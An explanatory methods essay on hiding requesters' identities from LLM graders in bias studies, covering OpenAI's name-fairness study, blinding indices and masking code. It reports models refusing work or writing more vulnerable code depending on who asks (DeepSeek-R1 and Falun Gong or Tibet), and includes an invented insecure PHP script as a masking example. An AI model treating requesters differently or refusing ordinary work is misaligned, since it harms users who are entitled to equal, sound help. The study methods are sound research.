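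The researcher can also give the grader a reference solution, a known good answer, or a rubric written for that one task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. A rubric gives the grader specific criteria to check, but it misses any flaw its author didn't anticipate. A reference solution can lead the grader to mark down an answer that solves the problem another way. Every requester's answers need the same rubric, and its author shouldn't know which requesters the study compares. For code security, the best combination is probably a neutral request, a masked answer and a rubric for the task.

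### Unit tests and static analyzers

Unit tests and static analyzers need little masking because they don't interpret the request, so they can't grade more strictly when the client is in Tibet.

Automated checks aren't perfectly blind to the requester's identity. A test that compares output word for word will fail a program that prints a Tibetan greeting instead of "Hello", even if the rest of the program works. Some analyzers find hard-coded passwords by looking for variable names such as `password`, so they could miss the same flaw in a program that calls the variable `mima`, Chinese for password. And if a language model writes the tests after reading the full request, it may write stricter ones for some requesters. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing one set of tests per task before they collect any answers.

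A bigger limitation is that these tools cover so little. Unit tests usually check that a program does what it should, so a payment handler can pass all of them and still accept forged payments. Analyzers can overlook a missing safeguard, such as a login check. Neither tool can score a cover letter or medical advice, which need a grader that can read the text.

### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

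*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented case of researchers hiding the requester's identity from an LLM grader. The OpenAI researchers tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. They collected about 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and others from two public datasets, and had OpenAI models answer them for users with different names. The names suggested a gender and, in some comparisons, a race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). The models got the name from ChatGPT's Memory feature or from a short profile, such as "My name is Ashley". GPT-4o graded the answers.

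In one part of the study, GPT-4o compared two answers to the same prompt, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, to judge whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. At first, the researchers specified which answer went to which group. GPT-4o then labeled nearly all differences as harmful stereotypes, even trivial ones. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often gave the same label. The two labels can't both be right, because if suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John is a stereotype, suggesting medicine to Mary and nursing to John isn't the same stereotype. Rewording the instructions several times didn't solve the problem.

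This was in effect a label-swap test, and GPT-4o failed it. Eloundou and colleagues don't report how often its answers were inconsistent, so the size of the grader effect is unknown. The effect might also be smaller for a grader that only rates accuracy, because a question about stereotypes invites this kind of reaction.

The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the groups and making GPT-4o work out the match. It saw two unlabeled answers and chose one of three statements:

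- Giving answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man would be a harmful stereotype.
- Giving answer 1 to a man and answer 2 to a woman would be a harmful stereotype.
- Neither would be.

The researchers then checked its choice against the real assignment. They ran each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, because GPT-4o tended to prefer the first or second option even after they swapped the answers. The final measure is a difference between two rates:

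net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that fit it in reverse

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" project ideas, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time, whoever is asking. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects, and in another quarter it will be the other way around, so the net rate is zero. The subtraction also limits the harm from an oversensitive grader. If GPT-4o flags too many answers as stereotyped, but the requesters' identities are hidden from it, its false alarms should be equally common in both directions and cancel out.

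With this method, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random chats for every model. It was highest for requests to write a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Even with masking, the grader could detect bias when there was more of it, so the low rates were not simply due to a grader that couldn't detect any. When the researchers tested earlier versions of four models, from before reinforcement learning (a late stage of training that rewards good answers), they found bias roughly 3 to 12 times larger.

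### Cleaning the prompts and answers

Some prompts and answers revealed the user's identity even when the grader wasn't given the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues dropped the tiny fraction of prompts that mentioned the user's name or that stated or implied the user's gender or race. They also replaced the user's name in answers with the placeholder [NAME]. Without the placeholder, GPT-4o consistently rated an answer that used the user's name as a harmful stereotype matching that name's gender.

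A name filter can miss other cues to the requester's gender. In one example, a user asked for a short biography of someone who loves to read. The answers for Kimberly and James both began with "[NAME] is an avid reader", but Kimberly's also mentioned "her passion for books", while James's used "he" and "his". On a scale from 0 (no harmful stereotype) to 1 (a clear one), GPT-4o gave the pair 0.94 and human raters gave it 0.10. The pronouns clearly matched the users' genders, which may explain much of GPT-4o's rating. The pair isn't typical, because the researchers published it as one of the three largest disagreements between GPT-4o and human raters in the gender comparison.

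The researchers also separated refusals from other answers. Chatbots sometimes refuse a request under one name and answer it under another by chance, and GPT-4o was likely to call such a pair harmful. These errors cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise. If the model refuses 1% of requests from everybody, about 2% of pairs will contain exactly one refusal. If the grader calls all of those pairs harmful, a test needs about 165,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a net rate of 0.1%. Without the refusals it needs about 9,500, assuming that reverse stereotypes are a tenth as common as forward ones, as they were in this study.

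Refusals distort quality scores too. DeepSeek-R1 often refused to write code for the Falun Gong. A refusal contains no vulnerable code, so counting refusals as safe answers would make the model look safer for this client than it is, while giving them the lowest mark would make its code look worse. A refusal may also reveal the requester by naming the client. It is clearer to report the refusal rate separately and score only the answers.

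If refusals are excluded, the remaining answers may not be comparable across groups. When the model refuses the hardest tasks for only one group, that group's average score rises. Researchers can remove most of this distortion by comparing groups only on tasks that the model answered for both.

### OpenAI's quality scores

To measure quality, GPT-4o saw only the user's message and one answer at a time, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria: overall quality, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone and politeness, engagement, and ethical considerations. Across 100,000 random chats answered by GPT-4o mini, the differences between genders were all below 0.1% and the largest difference between races was 0.15%, none of them statistically significant.

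OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for general readers, slightly overstates this result as a finding that ChatGPT gives equally good answers whatever gender or race a name suggests. GPT-4o had no reference answers to check accuracy against, and nobody compared its quality ratings with human ones. Averaging over random chats can also hide a gap in a few tasks. If one task makes up 1% of chats and answers to women score 5% lower on it, their overall average falls by only 0.05%. GPT-4o could have missed a gap, though it is unlikely to have hidden one by reacting to the names, since it graded without them.

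The researchers compared human judgments with the stereotype ratings and with GPT-4o's judgments of which of two answers used simpler language or more technical terms. They hired 454 people, who read about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison. Like GPT-4o, the people rating stereotypes didn't know which group had received which answer.

| What GPT-4o and people rated | Correlation | Agreement on direction |
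|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |

The agreement on gender is impressive, but it doesn't carry over to race. The Hispanic–White result is the weakest, and it is uncertain because it rests on only 43 pairs. Agreement on direction also means less when ratings are close to zero, since a tiny difference can change the sign. Still, the pairs can't fully explain the weak result, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 on the same comparison. Eloundou and colleagues fairly concluded that graders from other developers weren't substantially better overall, but a researcher studying one group should try more than one grader.

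OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations. By March 2026, it was using more than 600 prompts chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was still the grader, and the evaluation still measured gender stereotypes rather than quality. The user now gives a name in the opening message and the model's greeting repeats it, which makes masking harder because the full transcript would reveal the user's gender. The system card doesn't specify how much of this exchange GPT-4o receives.

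### Where cues hide

OpenAI's researchers mostly had to deal with names and pronouns. Answers written for an organization in a particular place can contain many more cues:

- **System prompt:** the client's name, location or politics.
- **Reasoning:** a model often restates who it is helping. A grader that scores only the answer doesn't need the reasoning.
- **Places:** addresses, phone prefixes, web domains and time zones such as `Asia/Shanghai`.
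- **Money and formats:** currency codes, units and the order of day and month.
- **Names in code:** variables, functions, files and databases.
- **Comments:** "Payments for Lhasa branch", for example.
- **Sample data:** test customers called Tenzin and Dolma.
- **Forms of address:** greetings, honorifics and pronouns.
- **Language:** dialect, spelling and habits of phrasing.

Dropping every answer that contains a cue, as Demir and colleagues did in their reward-model study, works if cues are rare. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, it could have removed as many as 65% of the responses. The remaining responses would have been those in which the model used the requester's description least, and perhaps those least likely to differ in quality.

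Sometimes the audience cue is the substance of the answer. When asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, ChatGPT suggested Asian fusion to a user named Quynh and American cuisine to one named Carole. Removing the cuisine and the restaurant's name leaves nothing to grade. Masking doesn't work for such answers, so the researcher has to decide whether the grader needs to know the audience.

### Dialect and phrasing

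Dialect is hard to mask because it can affect every sentence. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested whether dialect affects scores in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three versions of each, one with grammar mistakes, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all of them from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English.

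The models still penalized essays for informal language, non-native phrasing and grammar mistakes. Informal language lowered essay scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90, respectively. Grammar mistakes had a smaller effect. In mathematics and programming, most effects were small and not statistically significant, though Qwen scored mathematics answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower.

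The study is small, with 20 questions per subject, and style is arguably part of what makes an essay good. The dialect was also in the graded answers, not in a request. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on telling a grader to ignore who asked, because if a grader doesn't follow an instruction to ignore spelling, it may not follow one to ignore a mention of Tibet.

Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". The other avoided them. Several models gave plainer and less formal answers to the version with these features, most clearly for emails and job applications. Adding a man's or woman's name as a sign-off had no such effect.

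Deleting only the names from a request may therefore leave the stronger cue in place. The experiment tested models that answer requests, not graders, but the same kind of model often does both jobs. The simplest remedy is to write one standard version of each task and show the grader that version no matter who asked.

Removing cues from answers requires more caution than removing them from requests, because a cue can also be a difference the study is meant to measure. For example, if the model writes plainer cover letters for one group, rewriting every letter in the same formal style would hide the cue but also erase that difference.

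### Masking a payment program

Suppose a researcher wants to mask a PHP script that a model wrote for a bank in Tibet. The script below is an invented example with faults like those CrowdStrike described.

| Part | Original | What the grader sees |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You generate code for a financial institution based in Tibet. | Nothing |
| Request | Write a PHP script that records PayPal payments for our bank in Lhasa. | Write a PHP script that records PayPal payments for a bank. |
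| Line 1 | `// Payments for Lhasa Community Bank` | `// Payments for Central Community Bank` |
| Line 2 | `$secret = "lhasa2025";` | `$secret = "river2025";` |
| Line 3 | `$tibetDb = new mysqli("localhost", "root", "", "lhasa");` | `$bankDb = new mysqli("localhost", "root", "", "river");` |
| Line 4 | `$payer = $_GET["payer"];` | `$payer = $_GET["payer"];` |
| Line 5 | `$yuan = $_GET["amount"];` | `$euros = $_GET["amount"];` |
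| Line 6 | `$tibetDb->query("INSERT INTO payments VALUES ('$payer', '$yuan', 'CNY')");` | `$bankDb->query("INSERT INTO payments VALUES ('$payer', '$euros', 'EUR')");` |
| Line 7 | `echo "Tashi delek, $payer!";` | `echo "Hello, $payer!";` |

Line 1 is only a comment, so any ordinary bank name will do.

Line 2 contains a flaw because anyone who can read the code can read the secret. The replacement has to be just as insecure. If the researcher wrote `[SECRET]` instead, the line would look like a blank for the developer to fill in, and the grader might not count it as a flaw. A long random string would look like a stronger secret than the original.

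In line 3, the researcher renames the variable and the database but keeps the administrator login with its empty password. The variable appears again in line 6, and if the researcher forgets to rename it there, the masked script will crash even though the original ran.

Line 4 contains no cue and stays as it is.

The replacement for the yuan in lines 5 and 6 needs to be a currency that code can handle the same way. The euro also has two decimal places and a three-letter code, so it fits the same database column. The Japanese yen has no decimal places in everyday use, so switching to yen could make correct code look wrong.

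The Tibetan greeting that opens line 7 becomes "Hello". The script still prints the payer's input without sanitizing it, so an attacker can insert code into the page.

The masked script should have exactly the same faults as the original: an exposed secret, a database login with no password, user input placed directly into a database command, user input printed to the page, and no check that the payment data came from PayPal.

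### Placeholders, substitutes and rewriting

The payment script replaces revealing details with ordinary ones, called neutral substitutes. These usually keep code working and leave little sign of the change, but somebody has to choose them carefully and apply them consistently.

Fixed placeholders such as [NAME] or [PLACE] are quicker, and anyone can see what the researcher removed. They work better in plain text than in code. A variable called `$[PLACE]Db` is invalid PHP, which was one of the faults CrowdStrike reported in the code for the Tibetan client, so a careless mask could create the flaw the study is looking for. Placeholders also show the grader that information has been hidden.

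A researcher can instead have a language model rewrite the whole answer without audience cues. The model can catch cues that a word list would miss, such as an honorific or an unusual turn of phrase, but it may change the meaning. Van Koevering and Field had human readers check requests that GPT-4 had rewritten. For 57 of the 60 requests, a majority of readers judged that the rewritten version still asked for the same thing. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 14%. Readers also rated the rewritten requests as somewhat less realistic than real ones, at 3.84 against 4.37 on a 5-point scale. These were short requests for documents, and a small rewriting error is much more likely to matter in a program.

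With code, the main danger is that the model repairs a flaw while removing the cues, since developers train these models to write good code. It might move the secret in line 2 out of the script, or make the database command in line 6 safe. If it repaired a quarter of the flawed programs in CrowdStrike's data, the flagged answers would fall from 68 to 51 for the Tibetan industrial control system and from about 48 to 36 for the baseline. The gap would shrink from about 20 programs to 15. If the researcher rewrote only the Tibetan answers, the gap would shrink to about 3.

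A model that rewrites an answer to remove audience cues can add a bug, for instance by renaming a variable in one place and not another. A safer method is to have the model list the revealing words with a substitute for each, and have a simple script make the replacements. The researcher can read the list, and the script changes nothing else in the answer.

Whatever the masking method, the researcher should run the unit tests and the static analyzer on both the original and the masked code. The results should match, including the failures, because a mask that makes a broken program work has also damaged the data. Changing `mima` to `password` may legitimately trigger a new warning from an analyzer that searches for that word, so somebody has to look at each mismatch. For text that no program can test, somebody has to compare at least a sample of the original and masked versions side by side.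 These checks find damage, but they can't show whether a reader can still work out who asked.

### Masking every group the same way

The researcher has to apply the same procedure to every group, including the baseline with no stated identity. Masking can itself lower a score, because a placeholder may make an answer look unfinished or harder to follow. If the Tibetan answers contain seven placeholders each and the baseline answers contain none, the placeholders alone could produce a score gap, even if the grader can't identify the group.

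Applying the same list of replacements to all the answers isn't always enough, because the baseline answers may have fewer words to replace. Neutral substitutes reduce this problem. If the study uses placeholders, the researcher can also replace ordinary details in the baseline answers, such as "dollar" with [CURRENCY] and a customer's name with [NAME].

The researcher can also measure the placeholders' effect directly by adding them to baseline answers that contain no audience cues and having the grader score each answer with and without them. The mean paired shift, calculated as in a label-swap test, shows how much the placeholders change scores on average. If they lower scores by 0.1 points and the study is looking for a gap of 0.15, the researcher needs a mask that affects scores less.

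## Checking that the grader can no longer tell who asked

Masking can preserve every flaw in a program and still reveal who requested it. A researcher checks for this with a guess test, in which someone reads the masked answers and guesses which requester each one was for. If the guesses are no better than chance, the grader probably can't tell either.

### Running a guess test

The guesser can be a separate language model, a trained classifier or a person. It should see exactly what the grader sees, such as the neutral request and the masked answer. For the Tibetan bank, the guesser could be asked, "Is this program for a bank in Tibet or for a bank with no stated location? You may answer 'don't know'." Because the guesser is told the possible requesters, the test is a little stricter than ordinary grading, where the grader isn't told that the study is about Tibet.

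The researcher should also test the guesser on some unmasked answers. If it can't identify the requester from those either, its failure on the masked ones doesn't show that the mask works.

The guesser needs to be at least as able as the grader, because a weak guesser misses cues that a strong grader would catch. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes an online comment by somebody who walked over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams. A reader who connects the phrase with the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show can work out that the commenter lived in Glendale, Arizona, even though the comment names no place. A human guesser for the Tibetan bank should therefore know something about Tibet, since a programmer who has never come across the name Tenzin won't notice the clue.

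The researcher trains a classifier on masked answers whose requesters are known, then tests whether it can identify the requester on tasks it hasn't seen. The classifier can pick up faint statistical patterns that no reader would notice, so its success doesn't prove that the grader can tell the groups apart. But the test is a useful safeguard, because a grader may react to a pattern without being able to identify the requester, as the reward model in Demir and colleagues' study seems to have done.

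The most direct test is to ask the grader to guess who the requester was, but only after it has scored. The question suggests that the requester matters, and a person who has heard it will look for clues in every later answer. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) mentions the same risk with patients in drug trials. A human grader should finish all the scoring before making any guesses. A language model normally starts each call afresh, so the researcher can ask for its guess in a separate call. This also keeps the score from influencing the guess, since a model that has just rated a program critically vulnerable might guess "Tibet" for that reason alone.

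### The blinding index

A simple percentage of right guesses is hard to interpret when the guesser may decline to guess. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index that takes "don't know" into account. For one group, it is:

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

Suppose a guesser reads 100 masked programs for the Tibetan bank. It gets 55 right and 25 wrong, and answers "don't know" for 20. The index is (55 − 25)/100 = 0.30. A guesser would get the same result if it recognized 30 of the programs and got half of its other 50 guesses right by chance.

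An index of zero means that right and wrong guesses balance, as they would if the guesser tossed a coin or always answered "don't know". The index is 1 if every guess is right and −1 if every guess is wrong. The guesser may get a negative value because it tends to name the other group, or because it detected a real difference and connected it with the wrong requester, so a negative value doesn't mean that the masking worked especially well.

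Each group needs its own index, as these invented results for 100 programs per group show:

| What the guesser does | Tibetan bank: right / wrong / don't know | Index | No stated location: right / wrong / don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes some programs in both groups | 55 / 25 / 20 | 0.30 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.20 |
| Names Tibet almost every time | 80 / 10 / 10 | 0.70 | 10 / 80 / 10 | −0.70 |
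| Names Tibet only when it finds a cue | 40 / 0 / 60 | 0.40 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 |

A guesser that names Tibet almost every time gets a high index, 0.70, for the Tibetan programs even though it can't tell the groups apart. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) describes a similar result in an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, but so did 19 of the 21 who received a sham version. The index was 1 for the real group and −0.81 for the sham group. The sum of the two indices, 0.19, better reflects how little the guesses depended on the treatment. But averaging the indices can understate a leak. When the guesser names Tibet only after finding a cue, the average of 0.20 is half the index for the Tibetan programs.

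The index also needs a margin of error:

standard error = √((share right + share wrong − index²) / number of answers)

For the index of 0.30, the standard error is √((0.55 + 0.25 − 0.09)/100), or about 0.084, and the 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.47. With 400 answers per group, the interval is never wider than about ±0.1. Some trialists consider blinding successful if the index is below 0.2, or more leniently 0.3, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend relying on the estimate and its interval instead of a cutoff.

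A large study can detect a leak that is too small to matter. In one example, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had made the initial reading of a heart scan. With more than 1,700 readings in each group, the blinding indices were only 0.07 and 0.09, but neither confidence interval included zero.

The researcher can judge whether a leak matters by combining the guess test with the label-swap test. In the table's first example, the guesser names Tibet for 55% of the Tibetan programs and 30% of the others, a difference of 25 percentage points. If a label naming Tibet raises the grader's vulnerability score by 0.12 points, the leak should add about 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03 points to the measured gap. This estimate assumes that the grader recognizes Tibetan programs as often as the guesser does, and that the grader's own guess affects its scores as much as an explicit label would.

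An index of zero matches random guessing only when there are two possible requesters. With five, a random guesser is right 20% of the time and wrong 80%, so the index is −0.60. It is easier to test two requesters at a time, or to drop "don't know" and compare the share of right guesses with 20%.

"Don't know" can also hide a belief. In a small surgical trial described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers asked undecided patients to guess anyway. Including those guesses raised the index from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and lowered it from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Each group had only 13 patients, so a few answers made a big difference, but it takes little effort to follow every "don't know" with a request for a best guess and calculate the index with and without the guesses. A language model may be especially likely to answer "don't know" if its training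 discourages guesses about people's ethnicity or politics.

### When a worse answer gives the requester away

If the model really does write worse code for Tibet, a guesser given CrowdStrike's findings could guess "Tibet" from a missing login check and be right more often than chance, even with perfect masking. This wouldn't mean the mask had failed, because the grader is supposed to see the quality of the answer. Hiding that quality would also hide the result of the study.

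Medical researchers have argued about the same problem for decades. Patients who recover tend to guess that they got the real drug, so a drug that works will reveal who took it. The statistician Stephen Senn wrote in *Turning a blind eye* (2004) that in a successful double-blind trial "there should be unblinding through efficacy".

Webster and colleagues contrast two patients who correctly guess that they are taking an antidepressant, one because of a dry mouth and the other because they feel better. The dry mouth is a side effect that reveals the drug whether or not it works, like a Tibetan greeting left in the code. Feeling better is like the missing login check. In *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) call unblinding through side effects malicious and unblinding through improvement benign.

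Malicious unblinding can produce an apparent effect where there is none. In a trial of vitamin C for colds that Webster and colleagues discuss, some patients could tell the sour vitamin from the sweet placebo. The vitamin seemed to work overall, but not among the patients who remained blinded.

Guesses based on outcomes can also be wrong. The physician Dave Sackett described a stroke trial in which the doctors expected the drug sulfinpyrazone to beat aspirin. They assumed that the patients who did well were taking sulfinpyrazone, but aspirin worked better. Sackett concluded that researchers shouldn't test for blinding. CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, recommended reporting such tests in 2001 but later dropped the recommendation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers describe how they achieved blinding, for example by making the placebo taste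 like the drug.

Webster and colleagues think Sackett went too far, because even a mistaken belief can bias a trial if it is more common in one group. That seems right, and the case for testing is stronger with language models because a researcher can easily edit an answer and ask the grader to guess again, but can't give a patient the same illness again without the side effects.

Expectations about quality can affect guesses even when the groups don't differ in quality. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) asked women in two fertility trials whether they had received the real procedure or a sham. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy, but of the 17 women who had conceived by the time they guessed, 14 thought they had received it, including 5 of the 8 who had received the sham. A guesser that expects bad code for Tibet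 may similarly guess "Tibet" for flawed programs in both groups. The researcher can detect this by comparing its guesses for flawed and sound programs within each group.

CrowdStrike's figures suggest that a guesser could learn little from quality alone. The vulnerability rate was 27.2% for programs whose requests named Tibet and 19% for those with no stated location. A guesser that answered "Tibet" for every vulnerable program and "no stated location" for every other one would be right about 27.2% of the first group and 81% of the second, or 54% overall if the groups were the same size. A guesser that is right 75% of the time must be using more than whether the code is vulnerable. The extra information could still concern quality, since the kinds of flaw might differ between groups, but a leftover cue to the requester's identity becomes much more likely.

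### Finding out what the guesser used

The researcher can first ask graders which words revealed the requester. Citing "Tashi delek" or `$tibetDb` points to a failure of masking, but citing "there is no check on who is logged in" does not. Lensen and colleagues also asked participants for their reasons. Among the women who correctly guessed that they had received the real procedure and gave a reason, 64% mentioned pain and only 8% mentioned pregnancy, so most of the unblinding came from the procedure itself. In the trial of psychedelic microdosing that Szigeti and colleagues reanalyzed, 55% of participants based their guesses on bodily sensations and 23% on mental benefits.

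A language model's stated reasons for a guess are no more reliable than a grader's reasons for a score, so the researcher should check them. If the stated reason is a variable name, the researcher can change only that name and ask again in a new call. If the guess stays the same across many such edits, the cited words probably weren't the main reason, or other cues were enough to produce the same guess.

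A second test repeats the guess test only on answers matched for quality. Each pair contains one program written for each requester, and both programs solve the same task, pass the same unit tests and have the same known flaws. If the index falls to about zero, the guesser was probably relying on quality. If it hardly changes, the answers still contain a cue to the requester. Scores from an unblinded grader are unsuitable for matching because they may already contain the bias being studied. Matching also covers only the listed flaws, so two programs with the same static analyzer results may still differ in ways a capable guesser can see.

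*Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* uses similar reasoning. The drug and the placebo did not differ in effectiveness in the sample, and the accuracy of the guesses did not change between weeks 6 and 12. Both facts make it less likely that patients recognized the drug because it was working.

The cleanest test starts with answers written for no particular audience. The researcher chooses half of them at random and inserts audience cues, such as a Lhasa address in a comment or a Tibetan customer in the sample data. Then the researcher masks all the answers in the same way and asks the guesser which ones had contained the cues. If the guesser identifies them better than chance, differences in quality can't be the reason, because the cues went into a random half and didn't change how the programs work. The guesser must have found something the mask missed,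 or a trace of the mask itself, such as an oddly chosen substitute. But the test covers only the cues the researcher inserted. It won't detect phrasing that the model adopts by itself when it writes for a Tibetan client, so it can't replace a guess test on the real answers.

Correcting the scores for right guesses is risky until the researcher knows what gave the requester away. Szigeti and colleagues developed a correction that estimates what a trial would have found if only half the guesses had been right. They simulated trials of a useless treatment that patients expected to help, and whose side effects let 70% of them guess correctly. An ordinary analysis found a significant benefit in 78% of these trials, and the corrected analysis found one in only 3%. But they warn that the correction can hide a real effect when the unblinding is benign.

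The simplest correction, dropping every answer that the guesser identified, can make a real disadvantage look like an advantage. In CrowdStrike's data, 68 of the 250 programs for the Tibetan client were vulnerable. If a guesser recognized half of those 68 from their flaws and the researcher dropped them, 34 of the remaining 216 programs would be vulnerable. That is 15.7%, lower than the 19% for requests without a trigger.

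### Repeated masking against a guesser

When a guess test finds a leak, the researcher can use the guesser's reasons to improve the mask and test again. Staab and colleagues developed this method to protect the privacy of people who post online. In each round, one language model guesses eight facts about a post's author, such as age, location and occupation, and explains its guesses. A second model then edits the passages that led to those guesses. The rounds continue until the guesser can't infer anything more or the process reaches a fixed limit.

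On 426 profiles of real Reddit users, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the facts correctly from the original comments. After three rounds of editing it guessed 45.3%, and after five rounds 41.6%. A commercial Microsoft tool that blanks out names, places and similar details only reduced the figure to 66.3%. Two rounds of editing with the guesser's reasons protected the users better than five rounds without them.

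Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. A model might guess that somebody who writes about lipstick is a woman, even after the editor removes every direct mention of the writer's sex. Staab and colleagues had the guesser label its guesses as based on evidence in the text or on a general association. Topic is less of a problem in a grading study because every requester gets the same tasks.

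However, each round of editing also loses some of the original meaning. When people rated how well the edited comments preserved it, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to do the editing. At the point with the best overall balance, the guesser's accuracy had fallen from 62.0% to 26.0% and the meaning score from 1 to 0.61. Further rounds lowered accuracy to 19.5% and the meaning score to 0.42, so each 10-point drop in accuracy now reduced the meaning score by about 0.29, compared with about 0.11 earlier.

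Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, propose using this ratio, the meaning lost per unit of privacy gained, to decide when to stop. They also found that the editor was often responding to leaks that weren't real, so they added an arbitrator, a model that checks each leak the guesser reports and ends the process when none seems real. With Llama 3 8B as the editor, the arbitrator raised the meaning score from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10, while the share of facts an outside guesser got right rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. Human annotators confirmed 90% of the leaks the arbitrator rated as serious and 3% of those it rated as invalid. In a small grading study, a person could do the arbitrator's job.

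Editing as little as possible also helps. The system in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) rewrites only the sensitive passages and tests each candidate version with a guesser and a "keeper", which checks that the useful content is still there. For code, the keeper can be a combination of unit tests, a static analyzer and a person who looks for flaws those tools miss.

A grading study should aim to leave the guesser unable to tell who asked, rather than mislead it into a wrong guess. In one experiment, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded the editor whenever the guesser was wrong. The editor learned to disguise cues instead of removing them, and a stronger guesser could still recover them. On difficult texts, the stronger guesser was right 43.0% of the time, compared with 37.7% when the training penalized every confident guess, right or wrong. Misleading cues could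 also affect the grader. If the mask changed a bank in Lhasa to a bank in Dallas, the guesser would be wrong, but the grader could react to the new apparent requester.

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes choosing a stopping point as a risk assessment that weighs the danger of disclosure against the text's purpose. A privacy tool can lose some of a text's meaning to protect somebody's identity, but in a study of code quality, the researcher should reject any edit that changes a flaw, such as a missing login check, however revealing the passage is. The researcher should stop editing when the indices for both groups are close to zero, or when the only cues left are part of the answer's quality or substance.

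The last guess test should use a new guesser, at least as capable as the grader, and answers that were not used to develop the mask. Otherwise the mask may work only against one guesser on one set of answers. If the test still shows a leak, reporting its size and estimating its effect on the scores is better than continuing to edit.

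## Comparing blinded and unblinded scores

Once a guess test shows that graders can't identify the requester, the researcher can score the answers with and without the audience cues and see how much of the gap remains without them. Both rounds of scoring have to use the same answers, because if the model writes a new batch for the blinded round, ordinary variation between batches is mixed with the effect of hiding the requester.

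### Splitting the gap

The full design uses two sets of masked answers, one written for requester A and one for requester B. The grader scores every answer in three separate calls, one with a request that names A, one with a request that names B, and one with a request that names nobody. This applies the label-swap procedure to the study's own answers, so it can show how much of the study's gap comes from the grader.

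Suppose A is a bank in Dallas and B is a bank in Lhasa, and scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer code. The averages below are invented:

| Answers written for | Label: Dallas | Label: Lhasa | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas (A) | 80 | 77 | 79 |
| Lhasa (B) | 78 | 72 | 76 |

Two letters can stand for each labeled average, the first for the true audience and the second for the label. An ordinary unblinded study has only AA (80) and BB (72), so it reports a gap of 8 points. With AB (77) and BA (78), the researcher can split that gap in two ways:

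AA − BB = (AA − BA) + (BA − BB) = 2 + 6

AA − BB = (AB − BB) + (AA − AB) = 5 + 3

On each line, the first bracket compares different answers under the same label, which gives the answer effect. The second bracket compares the same answers under different labels, which gives the grader effect. The answer effect is 2 points when every answer is labeled as being for Dallas and 5 when every answer is labeled as being for Lhasa. Neither split is more correct. The averages are 3.5 points for the answers and 4.5 for the grader, but a researcher who reports them should also give both splits, because the averages alone don't show the range.

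The two orders disagree because the label and the answers interact:

interaction = (AA − AB) − (BA − BB) = 3 − 6 = −3

The Lhasa label lowers the Dallas answers' scores by 3 points and the Lhasa answers' scores by 6. This may be because the label makes the grader look harder for flaws and the Lhasa answers contain more borderline ones. Or the masking may have missed a cue, such as a Tibetan customer's name, that makes the label more convincing. The researcher can repeat the calculation on pairs of answers with the same known flaws. If the interaction persists, a leftover cue becomes more likely. The interaction can also be positive, as in the reward model that Demir and colleagues tested, where answers scored higher when they appeared with the prompt they were written for.

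The column without labels gives a blinded gap of 79 − 76 = 3 points. Subtracting it from the unblinded gap gives the difference in differences:

(AA − BB) − (A without label − B without label) = 8 − 3 = 5

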